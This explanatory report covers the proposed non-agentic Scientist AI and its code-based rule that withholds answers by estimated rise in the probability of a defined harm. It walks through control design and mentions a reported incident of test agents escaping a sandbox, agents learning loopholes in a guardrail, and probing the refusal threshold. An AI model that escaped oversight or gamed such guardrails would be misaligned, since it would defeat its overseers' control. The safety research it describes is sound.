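# Withholding Answers by Estimated Probability of Harm in a Non-Agentic Scientist AI

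## Background: a predictor without goals and the need to withhold some answers

A Scientist AI is a proposed artificial intelligence that estimates how likely statements are to be true, without taking actions or pursuing goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, has worked on the idea since 2023, and LawZero, the non-profit he launched in Montréal in June 2025, aims to build it. Bengio and his co-authors expect such a system to speed up scientific research and to serve as a check on AI systems that act on their own.

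The design separates the model that makes predictions from the code that decides which predictions people see. Before releasing an answer, the code uses the model to estimate how much the answer would raise the probability of a harm that people have described in advance. If the increase reaches a threshold, the code withholds the answer. Even a model that gives only honest answers needs a check like this, because people can use true answers to cause harm.

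### The Predictor and its data

Most of today's chatbots begin as language models, which learn to continue text that people wrote. Developers then train them to give answers that human raters like. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that imitating human writing may carry over human drives such as self-preservation, and that rewards for pleasing a rater favour answers that steer the rater. They propose instead a Predictor that takes a query, made up of a context x and a statement y, and returns an estimate between 0 and 1 of the probability that y is true given x.

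A statement here means a sentence of ordinary language, mathematics or code that is either true or false, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030." "Hello!" becomes a statement when rewritten as the claim that a particular person said it. The designers rewrite nearly everything people have written in this way, and they call the method epistemic contextualization. In the training data, only direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven statements appear as plain facts. All other text appears as a communication act, a record that a certain source made a certain claim at a certain time.

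Suppose a hiker posts on a forum that golden eagles nest in a northern valley. The post enters the data as "this hiker wrote, on this forum and this date, that eagles nest in the valley". This leaves open whether eagles do nest there, so the Predictor has to assign that claim a probability. If training works as intended, the Predictor treats the post as evidence about the valley, whereas a language model trained on it learns to write like a hiker. So far, Bengio and colleagues have only listed requirements for this conversion, not supplied a finished algorithm.

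### Prior, posterior, odds and log-odds

The Predictor should return a posterior probability, as defined in Bayesian inference, the standard mathematical account of how evidence should change beliefs. The prior, P₀, is a set of probabilities assigned before any data come in. Updating the prior on Dₙ, a fixed dataset of n observations, gives the posterior, Pₙ(·) = P₀(·|Dₙ), where the bar means "given".

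The valley can serve as an example, with invented numbers. Eagles nest in one of every five valleys of this kind, so the prior probability of a nest is 0.2. Hikers report eagles in 80% of the valleys with a nest and in 10% of those without one, since a buzzard can look like an eagle from far off. Among 100 such valleys, 20 have a nest, and hikers report eagles in 16 of them. They also report eagles in 8 of the 80 valleys without a nest. So 16 of the 24 valleys with a report have a nest, and the posterior probability of a nest given a report is two thirds.

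The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p), the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

| | Before the report | After the report |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a nest | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Odds | 0.25 | 2 |
| Log-odds | −1.39 | 0.69 |

The report multiplied the odds by 8, the ratio of 80% to 10%. On the log-odds scale, this multiplication becomes an addition of ln 8, about 2.08. Adding ln 2, about 0.69, doubles the odds from any starting point, which makes the scale convenient for rare harms. A move from one in a million to two in a million is a tiny difference in probability, but in log-odds it is about as large as a move from 20% to 33%.

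A Scientist AI's prior ranges over causal models of the world, each of them a program that computes every variable from its causes and some random noise. The prior gives every such model some probability but strongly favours short programs. No computer can update this prior on data exactly, so the Predictor is a neural network that approximates the result. More computing power should make the approximation more accurate.

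The posterior can be wrong if the data are thin or the prior is poor. Bengio and colleagues' definition of "honest" allows for such mistakes. An honest Predictor is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often events occur, and its answers are not influenced by any preference about their effects.

### The Explainer

The Predictor can return its estimate in a single pass through the network, which is fast but somewhat unreliable on unfamiliar questions. It can also work more slowly with a second trained model, the Explainer, which proposes hidden statements relevant to the query. The Predictor then assigns probabilities to those statements and averages over them.

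For the query "hikers will see eagles over the valley next spring", the Explainer might propose the hidden statement that a pair of eagles nests there. Suppose the Predictor assigns that statement a probability of 2/3, and assigns a sighting a probability of 0.9 if there is a nest and 0.3 if there is none. The overall probability of a sighting is then 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.7. A real query would use a small sample of such statements. Bengio and colleagues compare them to a proof sketch, which can justify more confidence in a conjecture than a first impression would.

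A person can also read and audit the hidden statements, but this helps only with beliefs that are expressed in words. The designers concede that the network could hold information that the Explainer never expresses, and they do not claim to have solved that problem.

### Why honesty does not settle misuse

Egg collectors would also like to know where the eagles nest. An answer is honest if it fits the evidence, and an honest probability of 0.67 is exactly what a collector wants. An ornithologist might not tell a stranger, because she cares what happens to the birds, but the Predictor has no such motive to withhold the answer.

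Developers cannot simply train the Predictor to withhold answers that could cause harm. The design requires consequence-invariant training, which never rewards or selects the Predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. Bengio and colleagues rule out even a reward for avoiding harm, since any preference about outcomes is a step toward a system with goals. They instead use ordinary code outside the Predictor to withhold such answers. This report calls that code the policy layer, while they call it the Scaffold and its harm check the Guardrail.

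Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone asks whether eagles nest in the northern valley, and the Predictor's candidate answer is 0.67. People have already defined a harm event, H, as "within a year, someone takes eggs from an eagle nest in this district." The policy layer gets two more estimates from the Predictor, the chance of H if it releases the answer and the chance of H if it does not. Say these are 3% and 1%. Releasing the answer then raises the log-odds of H from −4.60 to −3.48, a rise of about 1.12. If the operators have set the trigger threshold, α, at 0.69, the rise exceeds it, and the user receives "noprediction" instead of 0.67. Another user asks whether golden eagles ever nest on cliffs. That answer might raise the chance of H from 1% to 1.01%, a log-odds rise of about 0.01, so the policy layer releases it.

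The 2026 paper uses this check for a narrower purpose than the example does. Its theorem concerns a Predictor that underestimates harm across many queries in a coordinated way. Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial queries and deliberate human misuse of an honest Predictor from their guarantee. The arithmetic still allows operators to choose an H that involves a human thief, and the Predictor is supposed to forecast what people will do with an answer. But that use of the check depends on the quality of the forecasts, and the theorem does not support it.

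### From a blog post to a theorem

Bengio's 2023 blog post *AI Scientists* described two neural networks. The first would generate theories in proportion to their posterior probability. The second would learn from the first to answer questions, and Bengio called it the AI Agent because people could use its answers to plan and act. He considered the theory generator the safest kind of AI, partly because it cannot answer questions directly. In those terms, the Predictor of 2026 belongs with the second, riskier network. It returns only probabilities for statements, but a user could submit the possible steps of a plan one at a time and keep those that score well.

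The post also included an early version of the refusal rule. Bengio wrote that a system that could estimate the probability of major harm from an action could reject the action when that probability is above "a tiny but human-chosen threshold". This version uses the total probability of harm, so it blocks too many answers when the harm is already fairly likely. In the eagle district, the chance of egg theft is 1% even if the system stays silent, so a ceiling of 0.5% would block every answer, including the one about cliffs. The 2026 rule avoids this by counting only how much an answer raises the probability of harm compared with withholding it.

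In 2024, Bengio and several co-authors worked out an upper bound on the probability of harm when nobody knows which theory of the world is true. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) brought the name "Scientist AI" into use and set out a research plan, without equations, for a system made of a world model that generates theories and an inference machine that answers questions. The plan foresaw three uses: a tool for scientists, a guardrail that vets the actions of AI agents, and an aid to building more capable AI safely.

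In the plan's summary, they mostly discuss guardrails for other systems. The Scientist AI would compute the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause various harms, and the action would go ahead only if people accept that level of risk. They also suggest checking the Scientist AI's own output. A second instance would examine a prediction, and the system would withhold it if publishing it would influence the world in ways that break ethical guidelines, for example by swaying an election. This suggestion already bases withholding on an answer's likely effects rather than its topic.

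The 2026 paper turned the plan into definitions and proofs, including the theorem on how rarely training should produce a Predictor that hides harm. It is also more cautious than Bengio's 2023 post, which said that larger networks with longer training "are guaranteed" to converge toward the best Bayesian answers. Bengio and colleagues now treat their formal accuracy claims as holding in the limit of unlimited data and computation, and they list premises that experiments still have to test. One is that the factual form of a statement keeps its meaning in fields where nearly all the training data are people's claims and few are verified facts.

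### What exists as of October 2026

The mechanism has been specified, but no test of the whole mechanism at scale is known. The designers do not want to start from an existing language model, because the guarantees assume a Predictor trained only on contextualized data. This rules out the cheapest route to a working system. As an intermediate experiment, they suggest retraining an existing language model with the Scientist AI objective on contextualized data, then comparing its safety and reasoning. In July 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) called essential to "training and evaluating core components of the Scientist AI at scale". That wording suggests that work is under way on parts of the system and that the whole has not yet been assembled.

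LawZero, which grew out of Mila, the Québec AI institute that Bengio also founded, has raised money faster than it has produced results. The Logic, a Canadian business publication, reported in February 2026 that the organisation had raised an initial US$30 million from donors and had since won a major grant from the Gates Foundation. In the same month, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, and his German counterpart, Karsten Wildberger, signed a joint declaration on AI in Munich (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). The declaration named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation.

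On 16 September 2026 LawZero (2026) announced that the two countries would provide up to C$300 million for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada. The announcement includes statements from Solomon, Wildberger and Canada's industry minister, Mélanie Joly.

LawZero's phrase "up to" sets a ceiling, so its wording is weaker than that of BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, which reported the full sum as "secured". According to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*, Canada is putting in C$150 million and Germany €100 million, or more than C$160 million. Those shares add up to slightly more than the ceiling, which rounding or the exchange rate could explain. The total comes from LawZero and the split from the press. The Canadian government's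 February release came out seven months before the commitment, so it cannot confirm either figure.

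## Why the refusal rule sits outside the predictor

Developers could in principle teach the Predictor to refuse, as they teach chatbots, but they would have to score refusals. Suppose two versions of the Predictor forecast equally well, and both put the chance of a nest in the northern valley at 0.67. Version A withholds that number from egg collectors, and version B gives it to them. If the score ranks A above B, it does so because fewer eggs go missing when people use A. The score then depends on an answer's effects, which consequence-invariant training rules out.

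Bengio and colleagues ban any signal that rewards, penalises or ranks a Predictor for consequences, whether those have happened, are predicted, or are merely wanted. The ban covers the training objective, the rule that updates the network's weights, and the choice among saved copies of the network. Developers therefore could not get around it by having raters mark dangerous questions in advance instead of waiting for a theft, because the marks would stand for a consequence that the raters want to avoid.

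Training the Predictor to refuse would also move the minimum of its training objective, which must lie only where its answers equal the Bayesian posterior. The posterior for a nest in the valley, for example, is a probability, and no probability represents a refusal.

The ban still allows forecasting. Training may include questions about what would happen if an answer were released, including harmful outcomes, and may penalise the Predictor when its answers to those questions deviate from the posterior. If someone later observes the effects of a released answer, developers may add the observation to the dataset for a future training run as an ordinary record.

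### From a reward for refusing to a hidden goal

Training the Predictor to prefer certain outcomes may affect more than its refusals. If developers rewarded it for every month without an egg theft, it could earn the reward by refusing to answer a collector, or by answering 0.05 when the evidence supports 0.67. The false number would probably work better, since a collector who is refused may guess why, so the reward would favour lying over the refusals the developers wanted. The same network also produces the harm estimates that the refusal rule relies on, so a habit of distorting probabilities could spread to those estimates too.

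In the 2025 research plan, Bengio and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. By their account, an ordinary classifier trained on observations has no goal, but it gains a preference if its developers make one class count double. Rewarding the predictor for refusing would give it the same kind of preference.

The 2026 paper formalises the idea. An objective is consequence-invariant if no Predictor's score changes when we swap possible futures that share one past and that the prior treats as equally likely, such as a coin landing heads and the same coin landing tails. An objective fails this test if it favours a Predictor because deploying it tends to bring about heads. After the swap, that Predictor tends to bring about tails and loses its advantage, so its score changes.

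Bengio and colleagues illustrate the effect on a Predictor with a marker that moves one step at a time, left or right, along a number line. Publishing a forecast changes the odds of each move. A Predictor with a hidden goal of keeping the marker at +10 would make forecasts that push it right whenever it was below 10, including at −5 and +5. But left and right are mirror images here, so an invariant Predictor that pushes the marker right at +5 must push it left by the same amount at −5. It therefore cannot steer the marker to +10 from every starting point. It can still steer the marker towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image, and they acknowledge this gap.

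The gap between the formal test and the plain-language ban matters for refusals, because "eggs stolen" and "eggs left alone" are not interchangeable outcomes. Bengio and colleagues argue that futures are always interchangeable at the finest level, random noise, so a reward for either outcome would still fail the test. They also say that the exact relation between the test and the ban needs more work, and that outsiders could hardly check the formal property from a model's behaviour.

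The safety argument assumes that no training signal pushes the Predictor towards any particular outcome, and training it to refuse would break that assumption. Whether a small, fixed set of refusal labels would produce hidden goals is an empirical question, though, and the designers report no experiment on it.

### A refusal is a decision

Deciding whether to withhold the valley's number requires an estimate of how much the number would raise the chance of theft, and a judgment of how much added risk is too much. Evidence about eagles and thieves can inform the estimate but cannot settle how much risk people should accept. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, Bengio called the threshold a normative choice that society makes, depending on the kind of harm. A Predictor trained to refuse would have such a limit in its weights, where nobody could look it up.

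Bengio and colleagues keep the estimate and the decision apart by defining three objects.

| | What it is | What it can return | In the valley example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | the trained Predictor | a probability | 0.67 |
| γ_Q | the guarded system: Q with the refusal rule applied to every query | a probability or "noprediction" | "noprediction" |
| Q̃ | the deployed output: what the user receives | a probability or "noprediction" | "noprediction" |

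Q has no way to return "noprediction". Only the guarded system can do that, after it has asked Q for the harm estimates.

The deployed output has a separate role from γ_Q. It is an event in the world, like rain in Montreal, so Q can forecast its effects. Q cannot issue a refusal, but the policy layer can use it to estimate what would follow if the user received "noprediction" and what would follow if the user received 0.67.

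The guarded system is one of several policies that could determine the deployed output. An operator could instead blank an answer by hand, or a developer could send Q's raw numbers straight to users. The safety theorem applies to the guarded system. When Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous, they mean that using it with the rule in place would lead to too much harm.

### Explicit, audited criteria

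Separating the refusal rule from the Predictor would achieve little if hidden preferences could enter through the policy layer. Under Requirement 5.19 of the 2026 paper, every selection step outside the Predictor must therefore follow explicit, audited criteria. Acceptable criteria include calibration on the fixed dataset, results on fixed test suites, and harm estimates from the Predictor itself. Bengio and colleagues present the requirement as sufficient for their analysis and leave open what else might be acceptable. They do not say who would do the audits or what an audit must include.

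Requirement 5.19 covers the choice between self-fulfilling forecasts as well as the choice between releasing and withholding an answer. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio gave the example of an election. If voters trust the system enough to follow its forecast, it could predict a win for either candidate and be right. The evidence alone doesn't determine which forecast to give, so the policy layer has to choose, and it may pick the one with the lower predicted chance of H.

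The guarded system therefore acts on predicted consequences, and Bengio and colleagues describe it as "intentionally consequence-sensitive". This does not contradict the ban, because the ban applies to training and the rule runs afterward. The rule's decisions change what users receive but not Q's weights. The Predictor's estimate for the valley is 0.67 whether or not the rule withholds it. Similarly, in the 2025 plan, a second instance checks an answer without changing the first instance's prediction.

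Operators could still undermine this separation without changing the code. Suppose they record thefts after each release, then choose the saved copy of the Predictor whose guarded system led to the fewest thefts. They would be selecting a Predictor for its consequences. Bengio and colleagues forbid this, but it would tempt any company that compares models by how they perform with customers.

### What the separation buys

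The refusal rule fits on one line, and anyone with access to the code can read it. An auditor can also put the same thousand questions to Q alone and to γ_Q, then list every answer the rule withheld and the estimate that triggered it. An auditor can't make this comparison for a chatbot with trained refusals, because it has no separate set of unrefused answers. The audit is limited because it shows only how the rule used an estimate, which still comes from a neural network.

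Operators who find a threshold of 0.69 too lax can lower it to 0.4 without changing the Predictor. They could also set a stricter threshold for anonymous users than for registered ornithologists.

Changing H takes more care, because operators must replace the sentence and also make sure the Predictor is accurate about the new harm. Bengio and colleagues require training to give a minimum weight to the harm questions that the policy layer will send to the Predictor. A Predictor trained with a focus on egg theft may do badly if the operators switch H to attacks on hospital computers, and they may then have to train it further. That training would not break the ban, since it would reward accurate forecasts of attacks regardless of whether attacks happen.

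The policy layer can also keep records, which the Predictor cannot. Q's answer depends only on the current query, but the layer may include earlier questions in the context it gives to Q. If a collector asks about one valley after another, the harm estimate can then take the whole series into account.

Code outside the Predictor can do more than answer or refuse. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, place the Predictor within a larger set of controls for AI agents. In their scheme, people define the unacceptable harms and the risk thresholds, and the code can let an action proceed, ask for further checks or human approval, or block the action and switch to a safer fallback.

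### Without the layer, no refusals

Without the policy layer, the Predictor never refuses, so anyone who copies Q's weights has a system with no refusals. A thief who copies a chatbot's weights has to do some work to remove its trained refusals. An operator can also stop the Predictor's refusals by switching the rule off or by raising α until nothing triggers it.

Bengio acknowledged to 80,000 Hours that somebody who wants AIs to replace humanity "could just remove the guardrail", and that technical safety is therefore not enough. He proposes a treaty under which countries would develop advanced AI safely, refrain from using it to dominate others, and share the benefits. In the 2025 plan, Bengio and colleagues also call for laws, regulation and treaties against misuse.

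This reply is political and depends on governments that have not yet agreed to such a treaty. The 2026 paper leaves deliberate human misuse out of its guarantee. It also proposes no technical way to tie the Predictor to its layer, such as hardware that would run the two only together.

The layer is also ordinary software, so attackers may be able to exploit flaws in it. Lu and Bengio describe an incident that OpenAI reported in July 2026, in which AI agents it was testing escaped an isolated environment. The agents reached the internet through an unknown flaw in the service that installed software packages there. A Predictor that works as intended would have no motive to attack its own layer, but people or other AI agents might. Lu and Bengio recommend several overlapping controls, with independent checks and monitoring. These would help a careful operator protect a layer, but they would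 have no effect on a copy of Q that someone runs elsewhere.

### A system that acts on consequences

A sceptic could say that the designers have only moved the agent from the network to the code around it, and Bengio largely agrees. In the 80,000 Hours interview he called the decision to release or reject a prediction "an agentic choice" whose only goal is to avoid dangerous actions. Bengio and colleagues add that the whole system may be agentic even if the Predictor is not, for instance when the code also calls an agentic model. But they claim that the design makes any goal in the system explicit, because people wrote it down and can inspect it.

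That answer is convincing for the plain rule, because code that can only release or withhold a number has few ways to steer events, and H and α specify what it steers away from.

The argument for a separate refusal rule is less convincing for forecasts that make themselves true. In the election example, the layer helps decide who wins by choosing which forecast to publish. If H were "riots follow the vote", Requirement 5.19 would allow the layer to publish a forecast of victory for whichever candidate the Predictor associates with fewer riots. Even with an explicit, audited criterion, the system would still be helping to choose a government. The layer could withhold both forecasts, which looks safer, but the requirement does not oblige it to. Bengio and colleagues' theorem does not cover the safety of agentic code built on top of the Predictor.

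### What a refusal tells the asker

In the example of 100 valleys, a refusal can give away the answer it withholds. The Predictor gives a 0.67 probability of a nest for each of the 24 valleys where hikers reported eagles. The other 76 valleys have 4 nests, so it gives each of them about 0.05. Suppose the rule withholds only the 0.67 answers, because they would help a thief. The thief could then infer from a refusal that a valley is likely to have a nest.

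A collector who has seen no reports starts with a probability of 0.2 for any valley. If he receives "noprediction" and knows how the rule works, he can infer that the valley is one of the 24. His probability rises to 0.67, the number that the rule withheld.

The leak arises because whether an answer is withheld depends on the answer itself. Operators could close it by withholding the answers for all 100 valleys, which would leave the collector at 0.2 but would also withhold 76 harmless answers. Ambiguity about why an answer was withheld would also help. Bengio and colleagues want the system to abstain when it is very uncertain, so "noprediction" might mean only that the Predictor is unsure.

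They do not discuss what a refusal reveals, and their definitions give an odd result when it reveals something. Suppose the refusal alone sends the collector to the valley, so that the chance of theft is 3% whether or not the answer is released. The baseline then already includes the harm done by the refusal, so releasing the answer adds nothing to it and the rule allows it.

The leak does show up in the system-level comparison, which measures the whole deployment against a system that never answers, from whose silence a collector learns nothing. Bengio and colleagues state that their framework assumes withholding is the conservative option and amounts to inaction. A selective refusal does not fit that assumption when the asker can work out the reason for it.

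People can also learn about the rule from refusals. Someone who varies a question in small steps learns from each reply which side of the threshold that version fell on. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio warned that an AI agent trained by trial and error on records of past rejections might similarly find a loophole in the guardrail. His remedy is to train the agent and the guardrail together, so that the agent does not learn to exploit questions on which the guardrail is unreliable. Developers can do this with their own agent, but not with a human asker.

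## Defining the harm the estimate is about

Every harm estimate the policy layer uses is an estimate of the probability of one event, H, which the operators define in a sentence. In the eagle district, they wrote "within a year, someone takes eggs from an eagle nest in this district". If they had written a different sentence, the policy layer would have withheld different answers, even with the same Predictor and threshold.

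H must be a statement that is either true or false. Bengio and colleagues also allow statements combined using "and", "or" and "not". They treat "Red is the best color" as invalid because it expresses a preference, and they do not promise that the Predictor would converge on moral truths. If H were "something unforgivable happens to the eagles", the Predictor would have to make a moral judgment that it may be unable to make. People have to decide what is bad and then describe it as an event that a witness could confirm.

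Bengio and colleagues leave the definition of harm open, calling it a normative decision that people should make. They write that a definition that held up while a capable system searched for ways around it "would, on its own, arguably already solve the alignment problem", the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. They argue that H can be imperfect here because only the policy layer and the safety analysis use it. Consequence-invariant training gives the Predictor no reason to look for loopholes in the wording of H, though a user such as an egg collector does have a reason.

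### When the sentence has several readings

Suppose the operators had written "destroys eggs" instead of "takes eggs". A vandal who smashes eggs clearly destroys them, but it is less clear whether a photographer does if he comes so close that the parents leave and the eggs go cold. The Predictor can give each reading of "destroys" a probability and average the harm estimates, just as it averages over the Explainer's hidden statements.

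A photographer asks whether the ledge opposite a known nest is close enough for good pictures. The numbers below are invented, and the threshold α is still 0.69.

| Reading of "destroys eggs" | Chance of H if withheld | Chance of H if released | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smashing only | 1% | 1.1% | 0.10 |
| Smashing, or scaring the parents away | 5% | 15% | 1.21 |
| 80% weight on the narrow reading, 20% on the broad one | 1.8% | 3.9% | 0.79 |
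| 95% weight on the narrow reading, 5% on the broad one | 1.2% | 1.8% | 0.41 |

With 20% weight on the broad reading, the policy layer withholds the answer, although it would have answered under the narrow reading alone. Bengio and colleagues intend this result. They want the Predictor to have "semantic coverage", meaning it never confidently rules out the intended reading of a sentence unless the data logically exclude it. A dangerous reading then raises the estimated probability of harm by an amount that depends on its weight, and at 5% the policy layer still answers the photographer.

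Semantic coverage is an assumption, and Bengio and colleagues propose ways to test it. The Predictor should give nearly the same probability to a sentence, its paraphrases and its translations, and it should not give high probabilities to two contradictory sentences. Operators could run these checks on H before relying on it. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues listed as an open problem how to turn a harm described in ordinary language into a variable with probabilities. They thought it impractical for people to label enough examples by hand. The 2026 design makes every statement the name of a variable. This settles the notation, but the Predictor must still learn what each name means from its training data.

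Data cannot clear up every ambiguity. Suppose the Predictor learns about egg thefts from a warden's register. It could take H to mean that someone stole eggs, or that the warden recorded a theft. While the register is accurate, every entry fits both readings equally well. If a thief then replaces the eggs in a nest with painted wooden ones, the register shows no theft, and the data begin to favour the wrong reading. Bengio and colleagues described this problem in 2024. They suggested keeping both readings under consideration and counting tampering with the records as a harm, so that the system tries to avoid the first instance of tampering.

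### What the author of H has to decide

Whoever defines H must first decide how severe a loss has to be to count. The cut-off could be the loss of a single egg or the loss of every nest in the district.

A longer time limit catches slow harms, but it also raises the chance that H happens without the answer. If the chance of a theft is 1% a year, it is about 9.6% over ten years. An answer that raises the first year's chance from 1% to 3% raises the ten-year chance only to about 11.4%. The increase in log-odds is 1.12 over one year but 0.20 over ten, so with the longer limit the policy layer releases the answer.

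Whoever writes H must also decide whose acts count. If H mentions only thefts by the person who asked, a collector can have a friend ask for him, and his own theft won't count. Writing "anyone" instead prevents this. Bengio and colleagues give two examples of grave harms, which differ in whose acts they count.

In their first example, H is true if the deployed system has escaped human oversight by taking actions that meaningfully reduce people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down. It might copy its weights to an outside server or persuade its operators to turn off monitoring. Only the system's own actions count, so telling a user how to disable the monitoring of a rival company's AI could do a lot of damage without making this H true.

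In the other example, H is that the system has caused economic, computational or political resources to concentrate in a single actor beyond a specified level. The actor may be the system or a third party, so H would cover a company that gained a monopoly through the system's advice. Bengio and colleagues add that the system must have done this "against Guardrail safety goals". An operator would have to remove that phrase, because it defines the harm partly by the goals of the rule meant to prevent it.

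Both examples are sketches. Neither has a date, and the authors do not define "meaningfully" or give the specified level. They chose harms that would take many coordinated wrong estimates because their theorem covers only harms of that kind. It does not cover an egg theft, for example, which can follow from a single wrong estimate.

H does not need to mention the answer's role in enabling a theft, because the policy layer compares the probability of H with and without the answer, and that comparison captures any help that makes theft more likely. An author could instead define H as an earlier event, such as "an unlicensed person learns where a nest is". This would be easier for the Predictor to forecast, since it would not have to predict what the person does next, but the policy layer would then refuse ornithology students as well as thieves.

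The same comparison covers information that is available elsewhere. If a published atlas already shows the nest, the collector will find it whether or not the system answers, so the answer adds almost nothing to the chance of theft and the policy layer releases it. An author who wants the system to withhold even public facts has to write that into H.

### A vague version and a workable one

A workable definition of harm to eagles is "before the end of 2027, anyone without a licence removes or smashes at least one egg from a golden eagle's nest in this district, whether or not anybody records it". "Within a few years, eagles in this district come to harm" is too vague.

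Storms, hunger and power lines alone might give the vague event a 40% chance. If theft adds an independent 1% chance when the system withholds the answer, the total is 40.6%. The table gives the chance of H if the answer is withheld, then the chance if it is released, with the rise in log-odds in brackets.

| Question | Vague H | Workable H |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a nest in the northern valley? | 40.6% → 41.8% (0.05), release | 1% → 3% (1.12), withhold |
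| Would a wind farm on the ridge pay for itself? | 40.6% → 60% (0.79), withhold | 1% → 1% (0), release |
| Do golden eagles ever nest on cliffs? | 40.6% → 40.6% (under 0.01), release | 1% → 1.01% (0.01), release |

Under the vague version, the collector learns about the nest, while a developer cannot find out whether her wind farm is worth building. Turbines do kill eagles, so some people would want to withhold the developer's answer too. They could define a separate H that covers turbines, which others could then debate openly.

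The policy layer can still release a harmful answer when the Predictor averages over readings of a vague H. Suppose the Predictor gives 80% weight to a reading on which "harm" means only egg theft, and 20% to one that includes storms and hunger. The collector's answer then raises the chance of H from 8.9% to 10.8%, a log-odds rise of 0.21, and the policy layer releases it. Bengio and colleagues expect an ambiguous H to make the system more cautious, and in the photographer's case it does. But it makes the system less cautious when one reading is likely to come true anyway. That reading raises the baseline probability of H, so the answer's added risk produces a smaller rise in log-odds.

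### What it means to cause harm

Whoever defines H can avoid some old disputes about what harm is. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, quote the philosopher Ben Bradley, who called the notion of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it with better-behaved ones. Naming a specific event is one way to do that. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues said their approach was agnostic between formal accounts of harm, as long as the harmful outcome could be represented as a yes-or-no event. These accounts still matter for the refusal rule, because they disagree about cases the rule has to decide.

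Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from a common philosophical definition, on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. They compare what happened with what would have happened under a default action, such as giving a placebo. The harm is the expected amount by which the person would have been better off under the default, counting cases where she would have been worse off as zero.

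"Counterfactual Harm" (Richens et al., 2022) illustrates its definition of harm with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments leave 80 of every 100 patients alive. The 20 who die under treatment 1 would have died without it, so its harm is zero. Of the 20 whom treatment 2 kills, 10 would have recovered without it, so its harm is 0.1 deaths per patient.

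If H is "the patient dies", the refusal rule treats these treatments the same. Each lowers the chance of death from 50% to 20%, so the policy layer would release a recommendation of either one. H could instead be "the patient dies and would have recovered without treatment". But nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment, and Richens and colleagues point out that outcome statistics alone cannot determine whether this H is true, so the Predictor would need a good causal model of the disease.

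Beckers and colleagues use a stricter notion of cause. Their account builds on Halpern's definition of actual causation, which concerns whether one event caused another. Under this definition, the event and the outcome must both have happened. Replacing the event with an alternative must change the outcome, possibly with some other facts held fixed as they actually were. The cause must also contain no superfluous parts. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), by the same authors, explains that holding no other facts fixed gives the "but-for" test, in which the outcome would not have happened without the event.

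For Beckers and colleagues, an event harms someone if it causes an outcome worse for that person than a default level of well-being. People may disagree about the default. If a diagnostic system misses an operable tumour and the patient dies, her family may compare her outcome with what a human doctor would have achieved, while the hospital may compare it with the best policy available, which was to use the system. Beckers and colleagues regard leaving the default open as a strength, because it shows that the dispute is about the default.

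Their example of a military drone shows how the two accounts differ. The drone has to decide whether to bomb a suspected rebel camp. The rebels are about to attack a nearby refugee camp and kill everyone there, but the drone bombs the refugees first by mistake. On the simple comparison, the bomb did no harm, because the rebels would have killed the refugees anyway. Beckers and colleagues hold that it did harm them, because the rebels did not in fact kill them. With that fact held fixed, the refugees would have lived if the drone had not bombed them, so the bomb caused their deaths.

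For cases like this, Richens and colleagues offer a more complicated measure, accounting for the path that led to the outcome. They note that the counterexamples to the simple comparison match well-known puzzles about actual causation.

The refusal rule follows the simple comparison. Suppose a gang is certain to steal the eggs from the nest in the northern valley on Friday. On Monday a collector asks about the valley, and on Wednesday he takes the eggs himself. The eggs are stolen with or without the answer, so answering does not raise the probability of theft, and the policy layer releases the answer. On the causal account, however, the answer helped cause the theft.

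An operator who finds that intolerable could rewrite H as "someone who learned the location from this system takes eggs". This builds the causal account into H, but it also means that H cannot happen if the system stays silent. The log-odds of a zero probability are infinitely negative, so Bengio and colleagues replace probabilities below a small floor with the floor itself. With a floor of one in a million, an answer that has a one in 10,000 chance of leading to such a theft raises the log-odds by 4.6, far above the threshold, so even the answer about cliffs might be withheld.

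According to *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of causation, a universal definition of actual causality has been hard to find, and some researchers argue for using several. That is a good reason not to build one theory of causation into the whole design. Leaving the theory to whoever writes H lets operators choose a different one for each harm, but they do have to choose.

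### Harms that nobody listed

If H concerns eagle eggs, a question about how to poison a reservoir does not raise the estimated probability of H, so the policy layer releases the answer. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the general point that their framework finds no Predictor dangerous if the system's answers cannot influence H. That finding is correct for H but does not cover other harms.

Operators can list more harms, but they should define each one as a separate event with its own check. If they joined the harms into a single H with "or", a common harm would hide a rise in the probability of a rare one, just as storms hid egg theft in the vague version. Even a long list leaves gaps, such as the nest just across the district border.

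In 2024 Bengio and colleagues described a different approach, in which developers would set up a process that generates data about harm instead of writing a safety rule, and the system would infer from those data what counts as harmful. This might cover cases that no one had thought of. They left building such a process to future work and warned that a specification produced by a language model might be unreliable. The approach would also give up an advantage of a written H, that anyone can read it and object to it.

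### Harms that come in degrees

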